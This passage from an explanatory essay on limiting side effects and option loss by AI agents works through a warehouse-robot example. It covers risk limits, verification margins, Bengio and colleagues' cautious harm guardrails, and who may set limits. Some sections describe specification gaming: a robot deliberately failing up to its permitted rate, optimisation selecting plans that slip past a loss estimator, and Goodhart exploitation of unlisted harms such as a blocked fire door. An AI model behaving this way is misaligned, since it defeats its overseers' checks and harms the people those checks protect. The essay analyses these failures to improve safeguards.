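| B 90% of the time, C 10% | 8.2 | 20.5% | 10% |

Mixtures like this are typical. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), when a limit on expected cost is binding, the best policy chooses at random between two actions in one situation, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the limit. In a small example from *ProSh* (2025) with a limit of 0.5, the best policy chooses each of two actions with equal probability, for an expected cost of exactly 0.5. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that mixing brings the average at one step within the limit only by moving the violation to the next step whenever the riskier action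 is chosen. A limit that must hold at every step rules out such mixing.

The same weakness appears when the chance comes from the surroundings instead of the robot's own coin flip. As *SteinGate* (2026) points out, many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe. A plan that has a 1% chance of destroying every later job and otherwise does no damage has an expected loss of 1%, so it would pass a 2% limit that Plan A fails.

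A guarantee that holds with high probability may still limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that every policy its method runs keeps the expected cost within the limit. That probability accounts for bad luck during learning, but a single run of a policy can still exceed the limit.

A strict enough limit on the average loss also limits the probability of a large loss. Since losses cannot be negative, the probability that the loss exceeds τ is at most δ whenever the expected loss is at most δ × τ. For τ = 20% and δ = 1%, the expected loss could be at most 0.2%, which excludes Plan A even though it never loses more than 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a less conservative conversion. It counts the steps a robot spends in an unsafe state and requires the expected number per run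 to be at most δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot be greater than this expected number. But this test is also stricter than necessary. If a robot enters an unsafe state in one run out of 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps, the expected number is 0.05, so the robot fails at δ = 1% although its chance of entering an unsafe state is 0.1%.

Lu and Yi calculate the probability itself, for costs that add up from step to step:

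1. The planner starts with a budget equal to the limit and deducts the cost of each step. It rounds the budget down and the costs up, so that rounding errors make the test stricter.
2. Working backwards from the end, it fills in a table with the probability that the budget will run out, for every combination of state, remaining budget and time.
3. If it has only estimated how the surroundings behave, it uses the worst probabilities that are still consistent with the data.
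4. It accepts a policy only if the resulting probability is at most δ.

The method needs a finite list of states and actions, which an office or the internet does not have.

### Spending the permitted failures

A limit on probability rules out the mixture of A and C, but it lets the robot fail deliberately up to the permitted rate. With τ at 20% and δ at 10%, the best policy is in the last row of the table. The robot pushes the shelves aside nine times out of ten and deliberately cuts through the wall one time in ten, which raises the expected task value from 8 to 8.2. The operators presumably meant the 10% to cover accidents.

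Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, found this behaviour in a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to reach its target safely in at least 60% of runs while using as little energy as possible. The standard method saved energy by sometimes abandoning the delivery. They propose ignoring the energy used in failed runs, so that failing with low energy use brings no benefit. In 1,000 simulations, this lowered the average energy used in successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7.

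They say the change matters most when violations are irreversible. An office that is 26 °C instead of 23 °C can cool down again, so a controller may reasonably trade some discomfort for lower bills. But if a plane crashes, the fuel the airline saved on that flight is irrelevant.

In the warehouse, the equivalent would be giving no credit for deliveries that exceed the limit. The mixture of B and C would then be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot would always choose B. It would still take risks that raise the value of its successful runs. A plan worth 10 with a 5% chance of bringing down a wall would score 9.5 and be allowed. The operators therefore have to choose a δ that they could accept as the actual chance of exceeding the limit.

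### The loss in the model and the loss in the world

All these probabilities come from the world model. If the model leaves out a cracked shelf, the verifier can correctly prove that a plan is safe in the model, and the shelf can still fall. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

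(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 0.90. Over 1,000 steps it falls to about 0.37. To keep it at 0.99 over 100 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0001.

Model error adds to the probability of excess loss that the specification already permits. If the verifier proves that the loss exceeds τ with a probability of at most 1% in the model, the real-world bound is about 1% + 9.5% = 10.5%. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the bound only to 9.6%, so the operators would gain much more from a better model.

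The bound is pessimistic in one way, because a wrong prediction does not always lead to excessive loss. But it holds only if ε is right for the steps the robot actually takes. A model that is accurate on the usual routes may be far less accurate in a corner where no robot has driven, and the average error rate from the usual routes would then understate the error there.

Nobody can give a credible probability for some things, such as what a person in the aisle will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could instead contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier could check the plan against each one. The plan then has to be safe whether the person stops, walks on or turns back.

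### How far below the limit to test

Suppose the measured loss, M, can differ from the true loss, L, by at most e. The true loss is then at most M + e. To guarantee that L ≤ τ, the verifier has to require:

M ≤ τ − e

The operators' ceiling is 22% and the measurement can be off by up to 3 percentage points, so the tested limit is 19%. Plan A still passes, but Plan B, whose true loss is 20%, fails if the measurement is accurate.

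A tested limit that always accepts Plan B and always rejects Plan C has to be at least 20% + e, because B may measure that high, and below 25% − e, because C may measure that low. A limit can meet both conditions only if e is less than 2.5 points. Otherwise, the operators must either give up Plan B or risk a hole in the wall.

Errors of this size can easily arise, because option loss is the difference between two estimates. If the total later value after waiting and the total after the plan can each be wrong by 1 point in 40, the loss can be wrong by 2 points, which is as large as Plan A's entire loss. Errors that affect both totals equally cancel out, so the verifier should calculate both with the same model and the same simulated events. Over ten tasks, errors of up to 2 points each can add up to 20 points if they are all in the same direction.

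If the measurement error grows in proportion to the loss, the operators should divide the ceiling instead of subtracting from it. For example, if the true loss may be up to 25% larger than the measured loss, a ceiling of 22% becomes a tested limit of 22% ÷ 1.25 = 17.6%.

Often the error bound itself holds only with some probability, 1 − β. The chance of exceeding τ is then at most the chance that M exceeds τ − e, plus β. The operators therefore need a second margin:

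P( M > τ − e ) ≤ δ − β

If δ is 1% and the error bound fails 0.4% of the time, the verifier has to test the plan against the remaining 0.6%. If the error bound fails more than 1% of the time, no plan can pass, even one that looks mild.

Small margins require a lot of data. In Lu and Yi's method, the number of observations needed to certify policies close to the limit grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin in probability, so halving the margin requires four times as much data. They prove that no method of this kind can avoid this growth in the worst case. With δ at 1%, the margin has to be below 1%, so 1/ρ² is larger than 10,000. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of states and actions. If no policy passes the stricter test, their algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

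### A cautious estimate of harm

These margins assume that someone knows the size of the error. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider what to do when several theories of the world fit the data but disagree about the danger. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe, but one member with an absurd theory could then block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate of danger among the theories that remain plausible.

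It ranks the theories by plausibility, their probability given the data and what seemed likely beforehand. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction k of the combined plausibility of that theory and every theory ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. In the invented example below, "harm" means a loss above τ caused by pushing the shelves aside.

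| Theory about the shelves | Plausibility | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| On a slightly uneven floor | 25% | 29% | 2% |
| Top-heavy | 10% | 10.5% | 30% |
| Cracked at the base | 5% | 5% | 90% |

With k at 0.1, the first three theories remain and the estimate is 30%. The estimate is 2% with k at 0.2 and 90% with k at 0.04. An ordinary average, weighted by plausibility, gives 8.6%. The guardrail rejects an action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C, which serves as δ for that action. If C is 10%, the robot may push the shelves if the guardrail uses the ordinary average, but not if it uses the cautious estimate with k at 0.1.

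The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. To be 95% sure that the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, k must be less than 5% of the true theory's plausibility before any data arrived. The guarantee holds even if the situation changes over time or the agent's own actions influence the data. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging process, the method can instead use the single theory with the highest product of plausibility and probability of harm. That bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify the amount.

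Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with noisy rewards. The game lasts up to 25 steps, but it "explodes" and ends early if a reward is too high, so pursuing the goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. When k was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When k was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

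The game had 1,024 equally likely hidden settings, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if k is below about 0.00005. With k that small, the guardrail was so cautious that it blocked nearly every action. With larger values of k, the estimate was still usually at least as high as the true risk, which is better than the theory guarantees. But this overall record came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, large values of k usually gave an estimate that was too low.

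The experiment also shows that C limits the risk of a single step. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions with C at 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of harm. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per step.

### One release and a whole deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the same researchers at the research organisation LawZero, describes a system that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln( p ÷ (1 − p) ), by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. The designers set this threshold low to allow for estimation error. A separate limit applies to the whole deployment.

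Both limits are needed because small risks can accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. One answer raises a 1% chance of harm to about 1.1%. If 100 of these increases added up, the chance would be about 99%, even though every answer was below the threshold. The paper suggests dividing the overall allowance among releases or tracking it as the system runs, but leaves the method to future work.

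The paper also supports testing with a margin. If the system's probability differs from the ideal one by at most a known amount, the guardrail can move its threshold by that amount. The ideal probability is the best conclusion from the available data, but it may still miss a danger. The main safety theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a system whose underestimates of harm fit together into a dangerous pattern. The theorem does not cover harm from ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the margin has to cover those.

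### Why errors gather at the limit

A limit gives the robot no reason to keep losses any lower than the limit requires, so whenever extra loss brings extra task value, the robot will choose a plan whose measured loss is just under the tested limit. With a 22% limit, a measured loss of 5% leaves room for a large measurement error, but a measured loss of 21.9% leaves almost none. If there is no margin and errors are equally likely in either direction, the true loss would exceed the limit in nearly half of such plans.

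Measurement errors matter more when the robot searches through many plans. Suppose the measurement wrongly passes a harmful plan 1% of the time. If the robot considers 200 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If harmful plans also achieve more than safe ones, the robot will choose one that passed by mistake. The error rate on typical plans is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate for the plan the robot selects. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, ensuring that an agent does not learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

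Combining the limit with a small penalty would help. The operators could also measure the chosen plan again with a method that was not used in the search. If the second method also has a 1% error rate and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmful plan passes both checks falls to 1% or less.

Independent errors are hard to obtain when language models do the checking. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models which rules for AI agents a fixed procedure could check and which needed judgement. On legal and financial regulations, GPT-4o was the strictest, wrongly calling only 1% of the judgement rules checkable. On the rules of a working AI agent, it was the least strict, at 71%. When all four models agreed that a rule was checkable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% on the agent's rules, where they tended to make the same mistakes. The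 models were classifying rules rather than estimating losses, and they were fairly old, though a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added was even less strict. These results are a good reason not to assume that the strictest of several models will stay the strictest, or that agreement among them removes the need for a margin.

Rhodes instead tests the check by changing the facts given to it and seeing whether its result changes. Operators could test a loss measure in a similar way by blocking an aisle in a simulation, where they know how much later value this removes, and seeing whether the measured loss rises by that amount.

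### Whether a few goals can stand in for many options

Even a perfect measurement of the auxiliary goals may miss damage to options that people care about. Suppose a plan destroys 5% of those options, and the designers drew their auxiliary goals at random from the full set. With five goals, the chance that the plan affects none of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 30 goals the chance is about 21%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 goals. If the plan destroys only 1% of the options, getting below 5% takes 299 goals.

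These figures assume that each goal detects only its own loss. In practice, one kind of damage often affects many goals, which is why five random goals were enough for Turner and colleagues in their small grid worlds. A blocked corridor interferes with almost every job in a warehouse, but a deleted file may matter to only one person.

The figures also assume that the planner does not favor plans whose harm falls outside the list. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so when a system optimizes against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the four warehouse jobs don't include getting people out in a fire. A plan that leaves a pallet in front of the fire door may then score better than going round, with no measured loss. The robot can choose this plan without intending any harm, because the limit restricts only damage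 to the listed jobs.

The designers can make such gaps harder to exploit by drawing new goals for the final check after the robot has chosen its plan. This helps only if the collection they draw from includes the missing option. A margin for measurement error does not cover the gap, because it allows only for mistakes about the listed jobs, and using the fire door is not one of them. For losses as serious as a blocked exit, the operators need a separate rule that forbids causing them, whatever the measured loss.

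## Who is entitled to set the limit

Until now, the warehouse operators have chosen every number and borne every loss. Suppose instead that the four later jobs belong to four tenants, Ann, Bob, Carla and Dan, in that order, and that a customer outside the building has ordered the crate. The totals are unchanged, but the table now shows what share of their job's value each tenant loses.

| Plan | Value to the customer | Ann | Bob | Carla | Dan | Total loss |
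|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go round | 6 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| B: shove shelves aside | 8 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| C: cut through a wall | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

An engineer can calculate these figures and the tightest feasible limit, but no measurement can settle whether Dan should give up everything so that the customer gets a better delivery.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe three value judgements behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how to deal with uncertainty. All three come up in the warehouse. Someone has to decide whether the customer's extra 2 points justify Plan B, and whether the operators should pay to clear a fallen rack before they let the robot do more damage. Setting the margin for measurement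 error involves the third judgement, because it affects who is harmed by a mistake. When a margin blocks Plan B, whose true loss is within the ceiling, the customer loses the extra 2 points. Without the margin, a plan whose true loss exceeds the ceiling could be approved, and the tenants would suffer the excess damage.

### Designers, users, tenants and governments

The designer's claim to set the limit rests on knowledge. If the penalty weight λ expresses how much the designer mistrusts the task reward, as Turner and colleagues suggest, nobody is better placed to set it. But λ also determines how much other people may lose, and two designers who mistrust a reward equally could still disagree about what the robot may do to Dan.

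Designers also want their systems to finish tasks. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Fixing a threshold in advance makes this harder, but it increases the incentive to produce low estimates. A designer who can't raise the 22% ceiling may still find a way to measure Plan C at 21%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step leading to the harm. In the warehouse, one assessor could estimate how likely a shelf is to fall and another how much the fall would harm Carla, so that neither knows whether the result will exceed the limit.

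Saisubramanian and colleagues treat tolerance of side effects as specific to the user. This makes sense when the rug belongs to the user, and Professor Baude could reasonably have decided how much of his own material Claude might put at risk. The warehouse customer lacks that authority over Plan C, which gives the customer the best delivery but takes everything from a stranger. Likewise, a user who answers a robot's questions about what it may change can give permission only for what belongs to the user.

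The people affected bear the losses and usually know best what their options are worth. The table gives each job a value of 10 points, but Dan may depend on his for a living while Ann has half forgotten hers. However, these people can be hard to find and consult. Some future tenants have not rented space yet. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, Koessler and colleagues note that harm may occur anywhere in the world. Regulators who need a boundary have to choose one. The US nuclear regulator counts people within one mile of a plant when it assesses the risk to individuals, and within 50 miles when it assesses the risk to society. A similar boundary for a limit on option loss would also determine who gets a say.

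Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. A public authority can act for people whom nobody can find, enforce its decision, and add up losses from several companies' systems. But it often knows less than the companies about what their systems can do and how people use them, and checking their estimates takes a lot of effort and expertise. It also can't set a separate limit for every aisle of every warehouse.

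Each candidate has a good claim to set a different part of the specification, so their claims conflict less than they seem to. A public authority can set an outer ceiling, particularly for losses to people who have no part in the decision. Tenants can limit what happens to their own jobs. The customer can ask for a gentler delivery than the rules require. The designer can estimate the measurement error and how far to distrust the task reward. A plan has to satisfy all these conditions, so each party can make the robot more careful within its own area, but none can relax a limit that someone else is entitled to set.

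### Combining several people's limits

Under this division, the tenants must still agree on any limit they share. Suppose they each name the largest total loss they would accept. Ann says 30%, Bob and Carla say 25%, and Dan says 10%. Ann, Bob and Carla can easily accept a higher limit because they lose nothing under Plan C.

Alternatively, they could each limit only the loss to their own job. Ann and Bob would each accept 15%, Carla 30% and Dan 20%. The table shows what happens if the robot chooses the permitted plan that is worth most to the customer.

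| Rule | Resulting limit | Plan chosen | Dan's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the four answers | 25% of the total | C | 100% |
| Average of the four answers | 22.5% of the total | B | 30% |
| Strictest answer | 10% of the total | A | 10% |
| Veto over one's own loss | 15%, 15%, 30% and 20% of each job | A | 10% |

One extreme answer barely moves the median. If Ann says 100% instead of 30%, the median stays at 25%, while the average rises to 40% and allows Plan C. But the median protects Dan no better than a majority vote would, and the majority gains from a plan that harms only him.

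The median can also select a plan that almost nobody wants. A standard result in voting theory supports using the median when each person has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Carla's preferences do not fit this pattern. At a limit of 25%, she loses nothing, because the robot cuts through Dan's part of the building. She loses 30% of her job at a limit of 20%, and 10% of it at a limit of 10%, so she likes 25% best and 20% least. Suppose two people answered 10%, one answered 20%, and two answered 25% for Carla's reasons. The median would be 20%, and the robot would choose Plan B, even though four of the five people would have preferred Plan A.

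Using the strictest answer as the limit protects Dan, but it lets anyone stop the delivery, including people with nothing at stake. If Bob dislikes robots and says 3%, no plan passes, even though Plan A would not affect him. If Bob instead had a veto only over his own loss, he could block only plans that reduce the value of his job.

A veto over one's own loss can still block useful work. If Dan lowers his limit to 5%, Plan A fails because he would lose 10%, and the crate stays where it is. Under Plan A, the customer gains 6 points and Carla and Dan lose 1 point each, so the customer could offer to compensate both and still be better off. But Dan could hold out for much more than his loss, up to 5 points if Carla accepts 1.

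Compensation would not justify the other plans. Compared with Plan A, Plan C gives the customer 4 more points and Carla loses 1 fewer, but Dan loses 9 more. Plan B gives the customer 2 more points than Plan A, but the tenants lose 6 more. If everyone can exchange points one for one, the bargaining should end at Plan A. That is a large assumption, since a point of the customer's convenience and a point of Dan's livelihood may have little in common.

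Some options, such as being able to leave through the fire door, matter to everybody in the building, including visitors. A system of individual vetoes would leave these shared options unprotected unless somebody listed them as their own, so the operators or a public authority would have to set the limits for them.

### What guaranteed-safe AI asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", meaning the risks that a society accepts, ideally set through collective deliberation. Their argument starts from measured failure rates, such as those of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Once developers have to supply figures like these for AI systems, they argue, society can require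 a particular level of safety rather than safety in general.

The history of bridges shows that failure rates can fall a long way, but neither that history nor the definition establishes how to decide which rate is low enough. The definition does allow several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. If each tenant's limit were a separate specification and a plan had to meet them all, each tenant would have a veto. A distribution could work more like a vote. Plan C meets three of the four limits, so if each limit counted equally, its total weight would be 75%, and someone would have to decide whether that was enough.

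### ARIA's work on deliberation

In October 2024, Britain's ARIA called for proposals for research on such procedures. It offered a total of £3.4 million to two to six teams, for up to 18 months. That was about 6% of the Safeguarded AI programme's £59 million. ARIA planned another £1 million for a later phase on how such systems affect society.

Several problems in the call resemble the tenants' problem. ARIA asked how representative groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and what bargaining methods could help when people's goals and tolerance of risk cannot be reconciled. It also asked how to draw up a societal risk curve, and how the organisations that build these systems could take effects on outsiders into account when they make decisions. Possible results included mathematical theories, algorithms and decision procedures that an organisation could write into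 its bylaws.

ARIA chose six teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads a project on combining people's safety preferences using social choice, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberative specifications. The other four projects cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations doing advanced AI research, and ways to verify safety without exposing private information. Under the call's timetable, the longest projects would have finished around October 2026.

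ARIA changed the programme partway through. It had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", systems that check what another AI proposes to do. In its second programme thesis, dated May 2026, ARIA judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and it shifts its focus to making society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to its mathematical toolkit, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. Its work on applications now focuses first on cybersecurity.

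The work on deliberation is unfinished. ARIA wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The thesis treats this as an open problem and doesn't propose an acceptable level of risk. It adds that people's attitudes to risk may be only partly known, a complication the warehouse example leaves out. If Dan is away and the operators have to guess his limit, someone also has to decide how cautious the guess should be.

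The change from an internationally agreed gatekeeper to a toolkit makes it harder to apply a publicly agreed limit. The gatekeeper would have been an obvious place to apply one, whereas each organisation that adopts the toolkit can write its own specification. An exact proof that a plan meets the limit doesn't show that anyone consulted the people who might lose out. Unless a regulator required deliberation, it would have to happen separately for each power grid, hospital or warehouse.

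A specification in the new thesis can be an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Like a limit on option loss, it has a baseline and a number. Someone could define "harmful outcome" as "Dan loses more than 20% of his later value", so the technical framework would not need to change much.

### Acceptable risk in other industries

Other industries have long used numerical limits on risk, and Koessler and colleagues review those limits for lessons about AI. The table gives some of their examples.

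| Setting | Risk | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US rocket launches | Debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| Various industries and countries | An accident that kills 1,000 people | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year |

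At the aviation threshold, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average. All these numbers limit the probability of physical harm, usually death. They cannot be used to limit option loss, because a 1-in-a-million chance of death and a 20% loss of later value are different kinds of quantity. The way regulators arrived at the numbers is more useful than the numbers themselves.

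Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, and most appear to have taken their thresholds from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill many people, the thresholds differ by a factor of up to 100,000. A number can therefore become standard after few people have deliberated about it, and regulators who think independently about similar accidents can reach very different answers.

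Some regulators have instead looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. The warehouse operators could similarly measure how much later value human forklift drivers destroy in an ordinary month, which would give them a starting point that the tenants recognise. But the tenants may have put up with the drivers' damage only because they had no choice, and a robot that works all night could do the same damage per delivery but far more in total.

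Few regulators have systematically analysed costs and benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, using aviation as the model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would suit AI, because revenue may leave out benefits such as scientific advances. Using it to set a limit on option loss has another drawback, because the customer's 10 points would count in favour of Plan C even if Dan received none of them.

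Some industries protect particular people more strictly. US oil and gas facilities must meet tighter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. By the same reasoning, the operators could set a lower limit for a tenant who could not replace a lost option, even if most tenants preferred a single limit.

The rocket example shows why somebody also has to divide the allowance. American regulators replaced separate thresholds of 30 in a million for each of the three hazards with a single threshold of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the overall level about the same. If three robots from different companies work in the warehouse and each has a 22% ceiling, together they could destroy well over half of the later value. None of the companies can prevent this alone, so someone with authority over all three has to divide a single ceiling among them.

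Many industries use two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Between the two, the company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With thresholds of 2% and 22%, being under the upper threshold would no longer be enough to make Plan B acceptable. The robot's owner would have to show that the 2 points the customer loses by choosing Plan A are grossly disproportionate to cutting the total loss from 20% to 5%, which would be hard. Unlike a single limit, this arrangement gives the owner a reason to leave some of the allowance unused. Someone still has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate, and critics call the principle vague and say that it can lead to harmful caution and stifle innovation.

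Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should not yet determine decisions about frontier AI on their own, because estimates of the risk are too unreliable. They recommend using them to help set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures apply. Crossing a risk threshold could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the company's decision. A strict numerical limit is easier to defend in a warehouse, which has a short list of jobs and a long record of deliveries. For a general-purpose agent on the internet, an estimate of option loss is probably no more reliable than an estimate of risk, so the same caution should apply.

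### Who sets limits in AI law

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their AI systems would be intolerable, which left the choice of threshold with the developers. Koessler and colleagues also quote the EU's AI Act, under which the remaining risk of a high-risk system must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", with no judge specified in that phrase. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act calls for measures proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability, but neither passage contains a number.

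One American proposal that did contain numbers came from a developer, Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft included sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill might make it even harder, legally, to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that it read like a victory for the company's business interests.

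A threshold for catastrophes is also far too high to protect ordinary options. Losing Baude's lecture notes or PocketOS's database would not cause anywhere near $1 billion in damage. If an agent destroyed $500 worth of work for each of a million people, the total would be $500 million, half the threshold. Perhaps a law about frontier models should concentrate on catastrophes, but then people would need some other protection for their files and rented aisles.

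In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate to give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups argue that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be allowed to set their own safety rules. Three bills in Congress respond to this concern in different ways, but according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

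| Bill | Who would set or apply the standard |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government sets safety standards, and its own evaluators test models inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations do the verification |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations do the verification, with no binding federal safety standards |

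These bills concern danger from AI models, and Hashim and colleagues report no number for lost options in any of them. The closest thing to a numerical limit is in the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal body limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. That would restrict what a system is able to do rather than how much it reduces other people's options.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability works more like a penalty than a limit. If cutting through the wall were such an action, the developer could still allow it and pay Dan afterwards if the delivery was worth more than the damages. A binding standard could forbid Plan C however much the delivery was worth. Liability doesn't require anyone to list Dan's options beforehand, but money may be a poor substitute for what he lost.

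None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". States could add protections but not remove federal ones. This applies the strictest-answer rule from the warehouse to governments. In the warehouse, the rule let someone with nothing at stake block everything, and a state could do the same if its rules mainly affected people elsewhere. But states usually set stricter rules to protect their own residents, which is closer to people vetoing a loss they would bear themselves.

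Lawmakers also have to judge what the public would accept. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their newsletter, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Lawmakers can learn from this which direction voters favor, but not what numerical limit they would accept. Asking people for a number would raise the same problem as asking Carla, whose answer depends on whose options the permitted plans would destroy.

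### Changing the limit later

Whoever sets the limit will sometimes have good reason to change it, such as when tenants move out, the measurements improve or the robot learns new ways to work. Koessler and colleagues note that greater benefits can justify a looser threshold, so pressure to loosen the limit is likely to grow as systems become more useful. If a forklift allows a delivery worth 14 points, the customer will ask for a higher limit. The tenants will gain nothing from it unless someone shares the benefit with them.

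A request to loosen the limit will probably come just after the limit has blocked something that somebody wanted. The operators could therefore apply a looser limit only to tasks that customers submit after the change, and require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the blocked task. The same precautions would suit a change to the violation rate α.

Tightening a limit needs less protection than loosening one, because a mistake usually means a missed delivery rather than the loss of somebody's options. The SAFE AI Act has a similar asymmetry. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Tightening can still do harm where stopping is dangerous, as it is for the car on the motorway, so even an emergency order has to leave the system something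 safe to do.

A change also affects plans that the verifier has already approved. The table sets out one reasonable arrangement for the warehouse.

| Change | Who should agree | Effect on earlier approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the total limit from 22% to 15% | The operators, or the authority that set it | Plan A's approval stands, but Plan B's lapses |
| Raise the total limit from 22% to 30% | Every tenant who could lose more | All approvals stand, and Plan C becomes possible unless Dan's own limit forbids it |
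| Raise the limit on Dan's own loss | Dan | All approvals stand |
| Add or remove a job, or change its weight | The job's owner and anyone whose share changes | The verifier has to recalculate every loss |
| Change the baseline or the reference action | Everyone the limit protects | The verifier has to recalculate every loss |

The last two rows need the most attention because changes to them can loosen the limit without changing the number. For example, someone could pad the list with jobs that nobody will ever request. The record therefore has to include the whole formula, not just the limit, along with who agreed to each change, why, and when any exception ends. The robot must not be able to edit the record.

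ARIA's second thesis describes software that could keep such a record. It would store specifications as structured objects instead of plain text, preserve their earlier versions and abandoned alternatives, and let people inspect where a choice came from. When two people's changes conflict, it would identify the constraint that fails. Suppose Carla lowers the limit on her own loss from 30% to 20%, while the operators raise the adequate task value from 6 to 8. The two edits are on different lines, so an ordinary text comparison would accept both. Together they leave the robot with no permitted plan, because Plan B causes Carla a 30% loss and Plan C makes Dan lose everything. The software should be able to show which limits are responsible, so that Carla and the operators can discuss the conflict before the robot gets stuck.

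Someone also has to decide whether a new limit applies to systems already in use. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals in deciding whether to impose new requirements on existing plants as well as future ones. If the warehouse ceiling fell to 15%, a robot bought under the old rule might have to work more slowly or need new equipment, and its owner would reasonably ask who should pay. Exempting old robots would avoid that argument, but Carla's and Dan's jobs would be no safer until the owner replaced those robots.
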